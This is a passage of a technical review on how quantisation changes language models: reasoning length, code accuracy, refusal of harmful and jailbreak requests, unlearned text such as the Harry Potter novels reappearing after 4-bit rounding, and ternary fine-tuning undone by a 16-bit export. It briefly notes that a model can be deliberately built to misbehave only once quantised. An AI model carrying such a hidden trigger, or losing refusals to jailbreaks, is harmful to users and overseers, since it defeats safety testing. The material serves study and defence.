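| 3-bit weights, AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 139 |

Rounding changed the model's predictions most where no next word was clearly the most likely, and there the quantised versions often produced words such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively". Lotfi and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of 50 such tokens at every step. On average across several tests and quantised versions, this shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% without lowering accuracy. With 3-bit AWQ, it removed up to 58% of the errors in the last column.

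The researchers conclude that quantised models fail because they don't end their reasoning, but this explains only about half the damage. Of the 3-bit AWQ version's 265 errors, 126 were of other kinds, compared with 53 in full precision. The damage was much smaller in larger models. One with 14 billion weights lost only 4% on average with the same method.

Findings differ on whether milder quantisation lengthens reasoning. Liu and colleagues found no increase in length in models that had lost little accuracy. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) reports that 4-bit and 3-bit models often reason for longer even when their answers remain correct. The extra tokens can cancel the gain in speed. If each token takes 30% less time but the model writes 50% more of them, the answer takes 5% longer.

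The number of bits in a model's name can mislead too. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested three versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B on 40 maths problems. The original solved 27, the 4-bit version 26 and the "2-bit" version 20. The "2-bit" version used 7.23 bits per weight because it also stored many tables of allowed values.

When activations are rounded as well, an ability can almost vanish between 4 and 3 bits. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) measured induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Qwen3-1.7B-Base kept 74.5% of this ability at 4 bits but 0.1% at 3 bits. Rotating the activations before rounding preserved 99.2% of it at 3 bits.

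### Code and other languages

The choice of 4-bit method can affect how well a model writes code a good deal. In *Quantize with Confidence?*, Afrin, Haque and Mastropaolo (2026) applied six methods to two models with 7 billion weights each. The table shows the share of 1,140 Python tasks that each version solved on the first attempt.

| Version | CodeLlama | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 23% | 41% |
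| AQLM | 27% | 41% |
| AWQ | 22% | 41% |
| GPTQ | 21% | 41% |
| GGUF | 21% | 40% |
| bitsandbytes | 18% | 39% |
| QuIP# | 12% | 32% |

Both models performed significantly worse than the originals when quantised with QuIP#. CodeLlama also performed significantly worse with bitsandbytes, but significantly better with AQLM. Some smaller tests showed larger differences, but these are weaker evidence. For example, on 53 Java tasks, bitsandbytes raised Qwen2.5-Coder's score from 45% to 60%, a difference of eight tasks that was not statistically significant.

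Quantisation also changed how the models wrote code. On 190 Python tasks from open-source projects, every 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-Coder wrote longer solutions, totalling 1,367 to 1,618 lines against the original's 988. Between 23% and 31% of their solutions were correct, compared with 27% of the original's. Afrin and colleagues report that quantisation did not affect the security of the code, but their analysis tool found no security problems in any version, including the originals, so it may not have been sensitive enough.

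These studies tested models almost entirely in English. Felicio included questions machine-translated into Portuguese, but only as a control, because a real comparison would need text originally written in Portuguese. Good results in English therefore don't show that a quantised model will work as well in other languages.

### Refusal and truthfulness

Audits have reached conflicting conclusions about whether quantised chat models still refuse harmful requests. Kaya cites one audit in which the refusal rate of some low-bit versions changed by up to 57 percentage points, and others that found little change in refusals at 4 bits or more.

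Kaya's own experiment suggests why. Kaya tested three models with 3 to 4 billion weights on two kinds of prompt. The first supplied the opening words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. The second was a jailbreak prompt, a request worded to get around refusal. The table shows how 4-bit rounding changed the share of replies that complied, in percentage points.

| Kind of prompt | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
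|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant opening supplied | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only the +6.2 and the −10.3 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The quantised Llama's refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. The size of the Qwen shift is uncertain. An automatic judge produced the figures in the table, but the shift was 19.4 points when calculated from Kaya's own labels, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33.

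Kaya then tested whether other errors of the same size as the rounding errors would have the same effect. Shuffled or random errors shifted compliance by only +0.4 points on average in Qwen and −1.1 in Llama. Reversing the sign of every rounding error shifted compliance in the opposite direction to the original errors, by −3.0 and +3.7 points, although neither shift was significant on its own. The direction of the change therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, did not shift compliance in either model. Two audits of the same model can thus reach different results because they tested different 4-bit files.

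Standard quality checks can miss such a shift. With only half the rounding error, Llama's predictions on ordinary text were almost unchanged, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points.

There is little evidence on how quantisation affects truthfulness. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, gave four models a multiple-choice test built around common misconceptions. The models scored about 35% before rounding, and 4-bit rounding changed their scores by between −2.4 and +0.2 points. All four had already been altered to forget certain texts, so the result may not apply to ordinary chat models.

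### Forgotten text that comes back

Zhang and colleagues studied how 4-bit rounding affects unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model, such as private data or copyrighted text. With unlearning methods designed to protect the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

One experiment trained models to forget the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent trains the model to predict the novels badly, and preference optimisation treats them as unwanted answers. The table shows how closely each model's continuations matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

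| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, outputs on other text held steady | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Gradient ascent, extra training on other text | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
| Preference optimisation, outputs on other text held steady | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
| Preference optimisation, extra training on other text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |

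Rounding did not raise the score of the control model, which was trained without the novels, so the text that reappeared in the other models must still have been in their weights.

This happens because unlearning changes each weight by less than a rounding step. If the largest weight in a group is 0.2, the step in Zhang and colleagues' scheme is 0.2/8 = 0.025 at 4 bits and 0.2/128 ≈ 0.0016 at 8 bits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.060 to 0.061, both values round to 0.050 at 4 bits, and the change disappears. At 8 bits they round to 0.0594 and 0.0609, so the change survives. Unlearning methods make such small changes because larger ones would damage the rest of the model.

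Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, measured the weight changes in Llama-3.1-8B and found them 47 to 828 times smaller than a 4-bit step. A weight close to a rounding boundary can still cross it. If weights are spread evenly within the steps, between 1 in 828 and 1 in 47 of them would cross a boundary, and each of those would move by a whole step. The rounded model therefore contains only a sparse and noisy version of the update.

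How much unlearned knowledge returns after rounding depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, rounding raised the scores of Sadhu and colleagues' unlearned models by at most about 5 to 7 percentage points. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) repeated the tests on news and books with Llama-2 7B. 4-bit rounding again did the most damage, while 8-bit results stayed close to full precision.

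The obvious remedy is to make fewer but larger changes, so Zhang and colleagues used a higher learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most involved in the text to be forgotten. This reduced the 75.6 in the table to 16.4 and the 66.0 to zero, but it had side effects. One model scored 0.2% on the truthfulness test, compared with 35.1% after ordinary unlearning.

Sadhu and colleagues changed about 3% of the weights and made every change at least as large as one rounding step. Accuracy on the hazardous questions then fell by another 4 points after rounding, and general knowledge stayed within 3 points of the original model's. *KUDA* (2026) also reports unlearning that held at both 8 and 4 bits, with some loss of general ability at 4. But *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found that unlearning was still generally weaker after 4-bit rounding than after 8-bit rounding.

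### A 16-bit export that undoes training

A similar loss can happen to models that are already ternary. To release such a model after fine-tuning, developers often convert the latent weights to bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only about two to three significant decimal digits, and then round them to ternary values.

Suppose a latent weight starts at 1.000, the threshold is 1.002, and fine-tuning raises the weight to 1.003. The ternary weight changes from 0 to +1. But the nearest values bfloat16 can store are 1.000 and about 1.008, so converting the latent weight to bfloat16 rounds it back to 1.000, and the ternary weight returns to 0.

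Sahai, Raj and Srivastava (2026), in *Lost in the BF16 Cast*, fine-tuned three ternary models on school maths problems and exported them using the procedures documented by the models' developers. The scores count an answer as right only if it has the format taught in fine-tuning.

| Model | Learning rate | Before export | After export | Changes that the conversion undid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-E 1B | 0.000003 | 58.8% | 0.8% | 96.3% |
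| Falcon-E 1B | 0.0005 | 15.8% | 16.2% | 0.6% |
| BitCPM 0.5B | 0.000003 | 36.1% | 0.4% | 95.3% |
| BitCPM 0.5B | 0.0001 | 26.4% | 26.6% | 4.0% |
| BitNet b1.58 2B4T | 0.0001 | 58.4% | 30.9% | Not measured |

Much of the apparent collapse comes from lost formatting. If the last number in the reply counts as the answer, Falcon-E's score fell by only 11.7 points at the low rate, BitCPM's fell by 23.1, and BitNet's rose by 7.6.

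Sahai and colleagues chose the lowest learning rate to study the effect, and Falcon-E's developers recommend one 160 times higher. But the low rate gave a far better model before export, so someone who compared only the scores before export might well have chosen it. Choosing the rate by the training-time model's loss on held-out problems would have avoided this mistake, since it led to a higher rate at which the export did no harm.

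In both unlearning and ternary export, anyone who tests the model before conversion is testing a different model from the one people will use. For the same reason, robustness proofs for one precision don't carry over to another. Researchers have also shown that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well in full precision and badly once quantised.

### What the remedies recover

**Testing the exact file** that will run is the most dependable safeguard. It doesn't fix the problems described above, but it would have caught them. Kaya recommends comparing every quantised version with its original on the same prompts, and using 8 bits where memory allows, since no 8-bit version shifted significantly after correction.

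The test has to be large enough to detect a small net shift. In Kaya's tests with a supplied opening, 4-bit rounding changed the verdict on about 18% of Qwen2.5-3B's replies. If changes in both directions were equally likely, the net shift on 100 prompts would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.2 points, so a real shift of 6 points would be easy to miss. With the 562 prompts that Kaya used, the standard deviation falls to 1.8 points.

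**Calibration data**, the sample texts used to decide how to round, can be chosen to reduce the damage to particular abilities. (Calibration in this sense has nothing to do with confidence.) Methods such as AWQ and GPTQ usually take these samples from general text. Safety-aware calibration would add requests that the model ought to refuse. Ordinary calibration doesn't reliably protect refusal. In Kaya's tests, AWQ removed most of Llama's shift but left 4.8 points of Qwen's 6.2-point shift, and GPTQ left about half of Llama's. Afrin and colleagues cite a study in which calibrating on code recovered part of the accuracy lost at 2 and 3 bits. Something similar may work for refusal, but neither paper tested it.

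**Training at the target precision** helps most where rounding does the most harm. In the tests described earlier, it regained about half of a reasoning model's score at 2 bits but added little at 4 bits. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* found it more promising than changing the prompt or how the model samples tokens, because it reduced both the loss of accuracy and the extra length of the reasoning.

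But the training must imitate the conversion exactly. Sahai and colleagues' ternary models were trained with quantised weights throughout, yet the export still undid most of the changes made at the lowest learning rate. When they used the export's arithmetic in the forward pass during training, the Falcon-E model scored 61 points higher after export than the one trained the ordinary way. Writing the trained ternary weights straight to the released file, without the 16-bit step, kept all three models within 4 points of their scores before export and needed no retraining.
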